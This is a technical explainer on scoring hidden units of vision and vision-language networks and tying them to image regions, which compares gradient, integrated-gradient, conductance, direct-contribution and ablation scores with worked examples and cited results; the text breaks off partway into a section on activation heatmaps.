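# Attributing hidden units to image regions, and why the same unit recurs across regions

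## Hidden units, image patches and what attribution asks

In the study of neural networks, attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the things that produced it. Some methods divide it among the pixels of an input image, but the methods described here divide it among the network's internal components, called hidden units or neurons. Suppose a model captions a photograph with the words "a horse in a field". A unit-attribution method gives each hidden unit a score estimating how much it contributed to the word "horse". Researchers then usually keep the units with the highest scores, find the part of the photograph where each is most active, and label each unit with a term such as "horses" or "water".

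Such labels have practical uses. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists model editing and reducing spurious correlations among the applications of this kind of research. An engineer who edits a mislabeled unit may well change something other than what they intended.

The running example is *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023), which searched a language model for units that turn visual information into related words. The model is small and old by current standards, but the line of work continues. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), on attribution and steering in vision-language models, cites the study. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) also computes a separate attribution score at each place in the image, but it scores the features of a sparse autoencoder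 (a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a combination of a few learned features) rather than the model's own units.

### What a hidden unit is

A hidden unit is an internal component of a network that outputs a number. In a convolutional network, the dominant design for image recognition until about 2020, the unit is a filter, a small grid of learned weights. The network places the filter over one window of its input, multiplies the input values by the weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function to get one number. It then shifts the window and repeats the calculation with the same weights, so one filter produces a map of numbers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write each number as $a_u(x,p)$, the value of unit $u$ for image $x$ at position $p$. They studied a network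 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Unit 150 in that layer took high values on airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as airfields and hangars. A threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a different collection of photographs.

A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into squares, or patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels cut into patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and passes the sequence of vectors through its layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions,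 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The hidden units discussed here are inside the MLPs.

An MLP unit has a set of input weights and a set of output weights. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$, then unit $k$ takes the value

$$A_i^k = f(w_{\text{in}}^k \cdot h_i)$$

where $f$ is a fixed non-linear function, and the MLP's output at that position is the sum over all its units,

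$$m_i = \sum_k A_i^k \, w_{\text{out}}^k$$

Ignoring constant terms, a hidden unit's input weights determine which vectors activate it strongly, and its output weights determine what it adds to the computation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these two sets of weights keys and values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in those terms. In the text model Geva and colleagues examined, one unit in layer 13 activated most strongly on passages that end with a range of times, such as opening hours.

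The MLP applies the same weights at every position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes it as equivalent to two convolutions with a kernel of size 1, so a transformer unit is in effect a filter whose window is one position wide. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows in code that identical vectors at different positions produce identical outputs. Each unit therefore has 196 values for an image of 196 patches, one per patch. A unit is specific to its layer, since different layers have different weights, but it isn't tied to any position in the image.

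### The captioning system

Schwettmann and colleagues analyzed a system with the common layout that Lin and colleagues describe, in which a bridge module connects an image encoder to a language model. The bridge in this system is as simple as possible.

The encoder is BEIT. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, trained this kind of network without labels by hiding about 40% of an image's patches and having the network predict codes for the missing ones. For each image, BEIT produces 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers. A single linear projection converts each vector into one of 4,096 numbers, the size that the language model GPT-J accepts. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, trained that projection on captioned images without changing BEIT or GPT-J. GPT-J receives the 196 projected vectors followed by the words "A picture of", for 199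 positions in all. It then produces a caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Schwettmann and colleagues always take the most probable token.

This setup is appealing because BEIT had never processed text and GPT-J had never processed an image. Visual information becomes words somewhere between the image and the caption. To test whether the projection does this translation, Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to each projected vector. Those tokens matched the image no better than tokens found for random vectors. On CLIPScore, which measures agreement between a text and an image, the projected vectors' tokens scored 19.17, the random vectors' tokens 19.22, and the finished captions 23.62. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation happens inside GPT-J, so they look for it in GPT-J's units rather than BEIT's. The test shows only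 that the image's content can't yet be read from the nearest tokens. The projected vectors must still carry that content in some form, because GPT-J has no other source for it.

Two weaknesses of the system affect what attribution can find. Merullo and colleagues report that BEIT passes on mostly coarse visual properties and often fails to convey the exact category, so some captions name a related but wrong thing. They also warn of "runoff", in which a language model that has correctly produced "the beach" may then mention a sandcastle because the two often appear together in text, whether or not the image contains one. Such a word results partly from the earlier words of the caption. Schwettmann and colleagues reduce this problem by explaining only the first noun of each caption.

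### From a patch to a word

To follow a unit's influence from the image to that noun, we need the unit's activation, its value at one position for one input, written $A_i^k$ above.

At each position, GPT-J keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention blocks and MLPs take this vector as input and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit relative to the others means a higher probability.

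The target is the output number that an attribution method is used to explain. In the running example, it is the logit of the caption's first noun, or of the noun's first token if it has several. The gradient of the target with respect to an activation is the rate at which the target changes when that activation rises slightly and the change passes through all later layers. Attribution methods combine activations, gradients and output weights in various ways to score a unit.

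A unit that is active at an image patch adds its output weights to the residual stream at that patch, but GPT-J computes the noun's logit at the end of the text. Only the attention blocks of later layers can carry the unit's contribution from the patch to that position, so the unit's effect on the caption depends on those layers as well as on its own weights. No attention block follows the last layer, so what its units add at the image patches cannot reach the noun.

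According to the model card *GPT-J 6B*, the model has 28 layers, each with one MLP of 16,384 units, for a total of 458,752 units. Each unit has an activation at each of the 196 image patches, so one image yields 89,915,392 unit-patch pairs. Schwettmann and colleagues show the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of their sample images.

### Where, what and to what effect

Three questions about a unit are easy to confuse because they sometimes have the same answer: where in the image the unit is active, what in the image made it active, and what the unit does to the output. Bau and colleagues separate the first two by noting that salience maps show which parts of an image a network uses, whereas they want to know what the network detects there. They also distinguish a unit that only correlates with trees from one that has a causal role in how the network processes them.

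In a photograph of a horse in a meadow, a hidden unit that detects grass would be active across the lower half of the picture. If the meadow were replaced with sand and the horse left alone, the activation would fall. Yet the unit may raise the logit of "horse" in the caption, because horses and pasture often occur together in the training data. An attribution method with "horse" as its target would then correctly rank the unit highly, since it contributed to the word. A reader who saw it on the list might label it a horse unit, although it never responded to the horse.

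The patch where a unit is active may also not contain what activated it. Bao and colleagues describe BEIT's outputs as contextualized vectors, meaning that the vector for one patch can carry information from the rest of the image. A unit in GPT-J might be active at a patch of bare grass because that patch's vector carries information about the animal standing beside it.

Bau and colleagues found a real case that closely resembles the meadow. They removed units from their scene classifier one at a time and found the four whose removal most reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort". Those units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Each unit responds to something that ski resorts contain, not to ski resorts as a whole, and the network uses the combination.

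How much a unit matters also depends on which output one measures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a 2018 paper, responded to an earlier claim that highly selective units, those that respond mainly to one class, may be useless or even harmful to a network. It found that removing a single such unit can cause a large drop in accuracy for one class. In the ski resort experiment, the average over all classes hid a severe effect on one of them, which shows how both sides could find support in the same network. Removing the 20 units most important to the ski resort class lowered its accuracy to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

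In language models, too, what activates a unit can differ from what it contributes to the output. Geva and colleagues took the text that activated each unit most strongly and compared the token that came next in that text with the token that the unit's output weights favor most. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10 of a 16-layer model, and they matched in at most about 3.5% of cases in the layers above. That is far more than chance (0.0004%), and the test is strict, since a near-synonym counts as a failure. The comparison also assumes that the unembedding can decode the output weights of early layers, which Geva and colleagues call a naive assumption. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the tokens that a unit's output weights favor as a description of what activated it.

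### The claim at issue

Unit-attribution studies tend to arrive at statements of the form "this unit explains this concept in this region". The project page of Schwettmann and colleagues has a clear example. Unit 9058 in layer 12 of GPT-J, it reports, adds language related to swimming, fishes and water to the model's prediction, and is most active on images and regions that contain water. For a picture of a lake, that amounts to saying that the unit explains "water" in the part of the picture where the lake is. The statement makes several separate assertions:

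- the unit is more active in the region than in the rest of the image
- the concept itself raises the activation, and not something that usually accompanies it
- the unit pushes the output towards words for the concept
- it does so through its activation in that region, and not through its activation elsewhere in the image
- it does this for the concept in particular, and not for most images or most words.

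Evidence for one of these assertions does not automatically support the others. A heat map of activations over the lake can show where the unit is active, but not whether it affects the caption. Switching the unit off across the whole image can reveal an effect, but not which patches it came from. Testing the last assertion requires other images. Schwettmann and colleagues make this assertion when they conclude that their procedure finds units "specifically tied to image semantics" rather than units that respond to images in general.

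Recurrence makes that conclusion harder to assess. The same unit can be among the top scorers for several regions of one image, as their supplement notes in passing, or for many different images. A unit has the same weights at every patch, so the architecture allows this, and sometimes it is expected. For example, a lake covers many patches, and a water unit should be active on all of them. But a unit that ranks highly for the horse, the fence and the sky in one photograph is a poor candidate for explaining the horse. It may respond to something the three regions share, or its output may raise the target almost regardless of the picture. A high score in one region is compatible with all of these possibilities, so labeling the unit from that region alone does not distinguish them.

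## How a hidden unit is scored

Most attribution scores are meant to predict the result of an ablation, in which researchers set the unit to zero (or another baseline value), run the network again and measure how far the target falls. Running every ablation is rarely practical. One image gives GPT-J almost 90 million unit-patch pairs, and testing each separately would take as many runs.

The available scores often disagree, and a small invented example shows why. Two units have activations $a_1 = 0.9$ and $a_2 = 0.8$, and the output they feed cannot rise above 1:

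$$y = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

The activations add up to 1.7, so the output is capped at 1. Ablating the first unit lowers the output to 0.8, a loss of 0.2, and ablating the second lowers it to 0.9, a loss of 0.1. Ablating both lowers it to 0, a loss of 1. The separate losses add up to only 0.3 because either unit alone brings the output close to the cap.

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) discuss a one-unit version of this problem, which they call saturation. They regard it as a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks. It arises, for instance, when the target is a probability already close to 1. (Their formula prints "max" where the example needs "min".)

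### Scores from gradients

The simplest gradient score is the gradient itself, written $\partial y/\partial a_k$ for unit $k$. Leino, Sen and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average it over a set of inputs and call the result influence:

$$\chi_k = \int \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k}\bigg|_{x} P(x)\,dx$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs that the researcher wants to explain. If it contains a single image, $\chi_k$ is the gradient for that image. If it covers all images of sports cars, $\chi_k$ identifies units that matter for sports cars in general.

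To test the measure, Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 units, kept only those with the strongest positive or negative influence on a class, and set the rest to zero. The full network recognized 14% of the chainsaws in their test. It recognized 71% with only its most influential units and 21% with only its most active ones. Selecting units by influence also worked better than selecting them by activation for the other four classes they report. They searched for the number of units that gave the best result each time, so these are best-case results.

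The gradient does not measure how active the unit is. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes $-x$ and passes it to the output. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to $-1$, yet the gradient with respect to the unit is $+1$. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, which is $-1$, gives the right sign.

Schwettmann and colleagues use a score of this kind for GPT-J. For unit $k$, patch $p$ and caption word $c$, it is

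$$g_{k,c} = Z_p^k \, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

where $y^c$ is the logit of the word and $Z_p^k = w_{\text{in}}^k \cdot h_p$ is the unit's pre-activation, its value before the non-linear function.

To see why this approximates an ablation, treat the logit as a function of this one value and draw the tangent line at the point where the model actually is. If the logit followed that line all the way down to a pre-activation of zero, the total drop would be the slope times the distance:

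$$y^c(Z) - y^c(0) \approx Z \, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z}$$

The left side is the loss from setting the pre-activation to zero. GPT-J's non-linear function, GELU, maps zero to zero, so this also switches the unit off. The approximation is "first-order" because it uses the slope and ignores curvature. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score "a rough heuristic".

Many researchers instead multiply by $A$, the activation after the non-linear function. The choice hardly matters for strongly active units, but it does for weak ones. By the chain rule, the GPT-J score equals $\partial y^c/\partial A$ times $Z f'(Z)$, and the activation version equals $\partial y^c/\partial A$ times $A$. With GELU, $Z f'(Z)$ and $A$ are 3.04 and 3.00 at $Z = 3$, and 1.08 and 0.84 at $Z = 1$. At $Z = -1$ they are 0.08 and $-0.16$, so the two scores have opposite signs.

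The main advantage of either version is speed, because one forward pass gives every activation and one backward pass gives every gradient, for all units at all patches.

In the example with two units, however, gradient times activation gives 0 for both. The output is flat around a sum of 1.7, so a slight change in either activation has no effect. The tangent line stays flat all the way to zero, but the real output starts to fall once the sum drops below 1. The score can also be too high. Suppose an output equals the amount by which an activation exceeds 1, and the activation is 1.1. The output is then 0.1, and ablating the unit lowers it by 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1.

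### Approximating a patch

A related shortcut is common in research on language models. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in a key detail, copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how far the output moves back towards the clean answer. Each patch needs its own forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces it with a linear estimate:

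$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $m$ is the measure of the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every activation in the model. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the total is about four. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that patching every attention head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster than doing it exactly.

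Gradient times activation has the same form, with zero in place of the second run's activation and the gradient taken on the original run. The scores depend heavily on which run the gradient is taken on. If both activations are zero in the corrupted run of the two-unit example, the output is below its cap, both gradients are 1, and attribution patching gives 0.9 and 0.8. Real patching gives the same scores, since restoring the first unit alone brings the output to 0.9 and restoring the second alone brings it to 0.8.

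Removing a unit from a working network, called ablation, tests whether the output depends on that unit. Restoring the unit to a network that lacks the relevant information tests whether the unit is enough to produce the output. When several units have overlapping roles, each can be nearly enough on its own even though removing it changes the output very little, so a small ablation effect does not show that a unit contributed nothing.

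The linear estimate works better for small changes than for large ones. Nanda found it decent for small components, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. A single MLP unit is a small component, which is encouraging for the GPT-J score, although Nanda's experiments did not involve image captions. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them with real patching. Missing an important component is therefore worse than including an unimportant one, because the check can remove candidates but not add them. Saturation causes such misses, so a researcher who ranked units by gradient times activation would never find the two units in the example.

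### Integrated gradients and conductance

Saturation is less of a problem if the gradient comes from many points between a baseline and the actual input. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to divide credit among input pixels. Applied to a hidden layer with activations $a$ and baseline activations $a'$, it gives unit $k$ the score

$$\text{IG}_k = (a_k - a'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k}\bigg|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')} d\alpha$$

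In the example, both activations rise proportionally from a baseline of zero. Their sum at stage $\alpha$ is $1.7\alpha$, which reaches the cap at $\alpha = 1/1.7 \approx 0.588$. Both gradients are 1 up to that stage and 0 afterwards. Each gradient therefore integrates to about 0.588, and the scores are $0.9 \times 0.588 \approx 0.53$ and $0.8 \times 0.588 \approx 0.47$.

These scores add up to 1, the full difference between the output and its value at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

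$$\sum_k \text{IG}_k = y(a) - y(a')$$

Neither gradient times activation nor one-at-a-time ablation satisfies completeness. This property makes it meaningful to say that a unit supplied 53% of an output, but only for the chosen baseline.

The formula above changes the hidden layer directly and may pass through combinations of activations that no image would produce. Conductance, the score that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, changes the image instead. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and measures how much of the resulting change in the output $F$ passes through the unit:

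$$\text{Cond}^k(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The sum runs over the pixels $i$, and the derivatives inside the integral are evaluated at the image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The chain rule splits the output's gradient at each pixel into one term per unit of the layer, so the conductances of the layer's units also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

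Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. Moving it inside the integral and applying the chain rule once more gives

$$\text{Cond}^k(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{d a_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along a path that is usually curved because the activations take whatever values the network produces as the image changes. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version neuron integrated gradients.

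The path can change the scores considerably. Suppose that as the image emerges from black, the first unit in the example reaches its full 0.9 before the second becomes active. The first unit raises the output from 0 to 0.9, and the second adds only 0.1 before the output reaches its cap, so the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the 0.53 and 0.47 from the straight path. If the second unit rises first, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, and the ranking reverses. All three results satisfy completeness, which fixes the total but not how to divide it. Dhamdhere and colleagues call conductance mathematically natural but do not claim to prove that it is the only correct division.

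In practice researchers replace the integral with a sum over $n$ steps. At each step they compute the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass, and multiply it by the change in activation since the previous step. Completeness then holds only approximately. With ten steps, the straight path in the example gives 0.45 and 0.40, or 0.85 in total, because the sixth step lands just beyond the cap. With a hundred steps, the total is 0.99. The sharp corner in the example makes this error larger than it would be for a smooth function.

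The extra passes do not always improve accuracy. Shrikumar and colleagues took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and reset the 10% of units whose activations differed most from the baseline. They compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for neuron integrated gradients with ten steps and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with their baseline values and needs no integral, had an error of 145.7. It took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 for ten-step integration, although the integration code was not fully optimized.

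DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how the network is built. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the near tie between integration and the single gradient, because they chose an output that avoids one kind of saturation. They advise against the single gradient in most cases.

### Scores without gradients

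The score that takes the least compute is the unit's activation, which needs one forward pass. It shows that the unit responded to the input, but not that later layers used the response. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Their activations are never negative, so a unit that raises the target and one that lowers it can have the same score.

Multiplying the activation by an output weight adds the missing direction. In some networks this gives an exact answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied image classifiers in which only two simple steps follow the last convolutional layer: the network adds up (or averages) each unit's activations over all positions, then forms a weighted sum for each class. The score of class $c$ is

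$$S_c = \sum_{p}\sum_k w_k^c \, a_k(p)$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight from unit $k$ to class $c$. Each term $w_k^c a_k(p)$ is the contribution of one unit at one position. Adding the terms over units gives a class activation map, which shows how much each position contributed to the class.

The class score $S_c$ is linear in the activations, so its gradient with respect to $a_k(p)$ is $w_k^c$, and gradient times activation, integrated gradients from zero and ablation all give exactly $w_k^c a_k(p)$. The three scores can disagree only when something non-linear lies between the unit and the target. Even in these classifiers, they would disagree if the target were the class probability instead of the class score. To obtain this linear structure, Zhou and colleagues had to remove later layers from several existing networks, and in most cases the removal lowered classification accuracy by 1 to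 2 percentage points.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, use the same product to rank units for a single image. They first label units by comparing where each unit is active with where human annotators have marked objects, materials and other concepts, then train a separate linear classifier on the network's activations. For a given image, they rank the labeled units by $w_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is the unit's activation summed over the image and $w_k$ is its weight for the predicted class.

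For a photograph classified as "fishing", the top units had the labels person, tree, river and water. When the classifier mistook a picture of gardening for one of cutting vegetables, the second-ranked unit had responded to the ground as if it were a table. But the weights come from the added classifier, so the ranking explains that classifier's decision, not the original network's output.

Transformers permit a similar calculation. Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a unit adds at the last position has its own term in the final logits. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, use that term as the score. In the notation used for GPT-J, unit $k$ gets the following score for token $t$:

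$$s_{k,t} = A_{\text{last}}^k \,\left(u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}^k\right)$$

where $A_{\text{last}}^k$ is the unit's activation at the last position, $w_{\text{out}}^k$ its output weights and $u_t$ the row of the unembedding for the token. This is the unit's direct contribution. One forward pass and some multiplication give it for every unit and every token in the vocabulary. Pan and colleagues apply it to LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models, and rank the units of all layers together.

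The formula leaves out whatever later layers do with the unit's output. Suppose an early unit adds a vector that the unembedding does not map to any animal, but a later unit responds to that vector by adding one that favors "horse". The direct contribution attributes the word entirely to the later unit, even though ablating the early unit would remove it. The formula can also overstate a unit's effect, if the unit adds a vector that favors "horse" and a later layer cancels it. A gradient passes through the later layers, so it includes these indirect effects, but only to first order.

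The two studies also score units at different positions. The unembedding predicts the next word only from the last position, so a unit's direct contribution at an image patch is zero. Pan and colleagues therefore select units by their activity at the end of the text, then plot their activations over the image. Schwettmann and colleagues, in their GPT-J study, score units at the patches themselves. A unit that responds to the image at the patches but is inactive at the end of the text could rank highly in the GPT-J study, though its direct score would be zero.

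### How the scores compare

The table gives the results for $y = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. In the direct contribution row, both output weights are 1 and the cap counts as a later layer.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path from zero | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
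| Activation times output weight (direct contribution) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Loss from ablating one unit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gain from restoring one unit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The direct contributions sum to 0.7 more than the actual output because the score ignores the cap. Restoring one unit at a time gives gains of the same size because neither unit reaches the cap alone. Each gain is real, but the two overlap, so their sum also exceeds the output. The ablation losses are small because the remaining unit still supplies most of the output. Only integrated gradients gives scores that sum to the output of 1, which it does by averaging over states in which the cap did not apply.

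Scoring methods also differ widely on real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they examined. For 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest scores under each method, ablated them one at a time, and correlated the scores with the resulting drops in the class score. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for influence and 0.07 for raw activation.

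The low figure for activation is strong evidence against using activation alone. The high figure for gradient times activation is harder to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, so the test favors a score that uses the gradient. The test also has the weakness of single ablations shown in the two-unit example, where removing either unit reveals little about what the two do together.

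Removing several filters avoids part of this problem. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance, the classifier changed its prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed the prediction for 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues give no corresponding figure for gradient times activation.

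In a further test, they used each score to choose filters for a new classifier, which had to distinguish five kinds of object from a few dozen images of each. Over four such tasks, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 68.9%, against 56.9% for gradient times activation and 46.5% for raw activation. With 20 filters, conductance had a smaller lead over gradient times activation, at 87.8% against 84.4%. Finding filters that matter to a whole class is a different task from explaining one image.

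### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger comparison. It scored the units of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Its method, CODEC, calculates each unit's contribution and then looks for groups of units that contribute together.

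A unit's contribution is a form of conductance, calculated in ten steps with the logit of the network's top-ranked class as the target. This gives a value for each unit at each position. Adding up a unit's values over the image gives one number for that unit.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer positions than activations. A unit might be active over much of an image but contribute from only a few positions. This held for both gradient times activation and integrated gradients, and for several choices of target, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one formula.

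Contributions were also concentrated in fewer units. To measure this, Melander and colleagues used the Hoyer index, which for $n$ values $c_k$ is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_k |c_k| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The sparsity index is 0 if all values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. It was higher for contributions than for activations at every layer examined, and the contributions grew sparser with depth. For a given image, many units respond but relatively few of them affect the decision. This gives some support to examining only the highest-scoring units, at least in the deeper layers of this network.

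A unit's contribution can be negative even though the activations Melander and colleagues recorded never are, so a strongly active unit may be lowering the predicted class's logit. In the early layers, units with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have equally large negative ones at others. This correlation weakened in later layers, where units came closer to having a consistent sign. As a possible explanation, Melander and colleagues suggest that early units respond to edges and textures that are correlated across an image, and that opposing contributions help cancel the redundancy, as some cells in the retina do.

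Separating positive from negative values before summing over positions, rather than after, can change a unit's measured contribution. For the analysis by layer, the researchers separated the values first, but the formula in the supplement sums first. If a unit contributes $+3$ from an animal and $-3$ from the background, separating first gives large positive and negative parts, while summing first gives zero.

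To find groups of units, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions and, for comparison, another on the activations. Each autoencoder describes an image as a combination of a few "modes", or weighted sets of units. On average, the autoencoders explained 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% in activations. The contribution modes corresponded more closely to ImageNet classes than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers.

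Part of that advantage may come from how the data were made. The target is the logit of the predicted class, so the quantity being explained changes whenever the prediction changes. Contributions therefore carry information about the network's answer that activations in a middle layer may not contain. We would expect contributions to agree better with class labels even if they were a poor guide to what each unit does, so interventions are more important evidence.

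For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best matched it and took the units with the largest weights in that mode. They either removed those units or removed every other unit in the layer, which they call preservation. For the class "black widow", a spider, removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the selected units were kept, the network could accurately classify black widows but few other classes.

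Across the sampled classes, units selected through contribution modes worked better in both tests than units selected through activation modes, and fewer removals were enough to eliminate a class. The effect of removal rose sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. The approach also worked for the broader category of dogs. Removing the associated units in layers 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and spared most other classes.

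These tests compare ways of finding groups of units. Unlike the GPT-J study, they do not rank units by their individual contributions to one image and ablate the top-ranked ones. A unit might get a large weight in a mode because it contributes to many images of a class, even if its score on a particular image is modest. The results support using contributions rather than activations to find groups, but they do not show how reliable a single score is.

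Vision transformers gave weaker results. Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on ViT-B, which has 12 blocks, treating its MLP units like the units of ResNet-50. Contributions were again sparser than activations, and in the later layers, removing MLP units chosen by contribution harmed the target class more selectively than removing units chosen by activation. In the last layers, the effect disappeared for both methods. Removing an entire MLP from one block lowers performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information around it, so no selection of units within one MLP could have had a large effect.

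The same bypass breaks completeness, so the integrated gradients of one MLP's units do not add up to the change in the logit. The chain-rule argument for completeness requires every path from the image to the output to pass through the layer, but in a transformer much of the signal passes around each MLP. The same would be true of GPT-J, whose MLPs also add to a residual stream.

The clearest evidence against scoring units by activation came from the residual stream of the vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the components that the activation modes associated with a class hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Melander and colleagues interpret these components as carrying information about the class while working against it. A researcher who labeled them by what activates them would identify the right concept but misjudge their effect.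 The pattern was absent when the researchers chose components by contribution, though each trial used only ten classes with ten images each.

Such scores are practical to compute for large models. On ResNet-50, ten-step integration took 293 milliseconds per image for all 16 layers, while a variant of gradient times activation took 93. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, integration took about 8 seconds for an input of 128 tokens and the variant took 0.72 seconds. A researcher could scan a large collection of images with the single-gradient variant, then recalculate the scores by integration for the images that matter most.

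## Tying a unit to a region of the image

A unit's score for a whole image does not identify the part of the picture that its contribution came from. Researchers use four main procedures to add a location:

| Procedure | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each patch | An image and a target | A score for every unit at every patch |
| Activation heatmap | An image and a unit chosen beforehand | A map of where the unit is active |
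| Tracing back | An image and one activation of a unit | A map of what in the image caused that activation |
| Ranking for a region | An image, a region and a target | A list of units for that region |

Readers usually see a colored overlay on a photograph or a list of units beside it, whichever procedure produced the result. But different procedures can place the same unit in different parts of the same image.

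### Scoring each patch

The GPT-J score is already specific to a region, since it gives each unit a separate value at every patch. Schwettmann and colleagues rank all the unit-patch pairs of an image in a single list, with the patch number beside each unit.

The top pairs often share a patch. In one sample image, where many of the top units correspond to words such as "cars" and "traffic", 19 of the 20 highest-scoring pairs are at patch 132. In another, where the words concern animals and aircraft, 15 of the 20 are at patch 119. If the patches are numbered row by row, both are just below the middle of the grid. Most objects that a caption would mention cover more than one patch, so these lists do not outline an object.

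The formula suggests a reason. By the chain rule, the gradient for unit $k$ at patch $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_p^k} = f'(Z_p^k)\;\, w_{\text{out}}^k \cdot \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial m_p}$$

where $m_p$ is the MLP's output at that patch. The last factor is the same for every unit in the layer. It is large at patches that strongly influence the noun through later attention blocks, so many of the units active there can get high scores together. Some patches also gather information about the whole image. A high-scoring pair may therefore owe its rank as much to the patch as to the unit.

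To score a larger region $R$, a researcher can add up the unit's scores over its patches:

$$g_{k,c}(R) = \sum_{p \in R} Z_p^k \,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

This sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of switching the unit off throughout the region and leaving it on elsewhere. It can rank units differently from the list of pairs, which favors units with a strong effect at one point over units with a weak effect across a whole lake or field. In the list, a unit that scores 0.004 at one patch outranks a unit that scores 0.001 at each of 30 patches, although the second unit's sum is 0.03.

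### Activation heatmaps

Since Pan and colleagues score units at the end of the text, they obtain the location in a separate step:

1. They read the selected units' activations at the image patches and arrange them in a grid.
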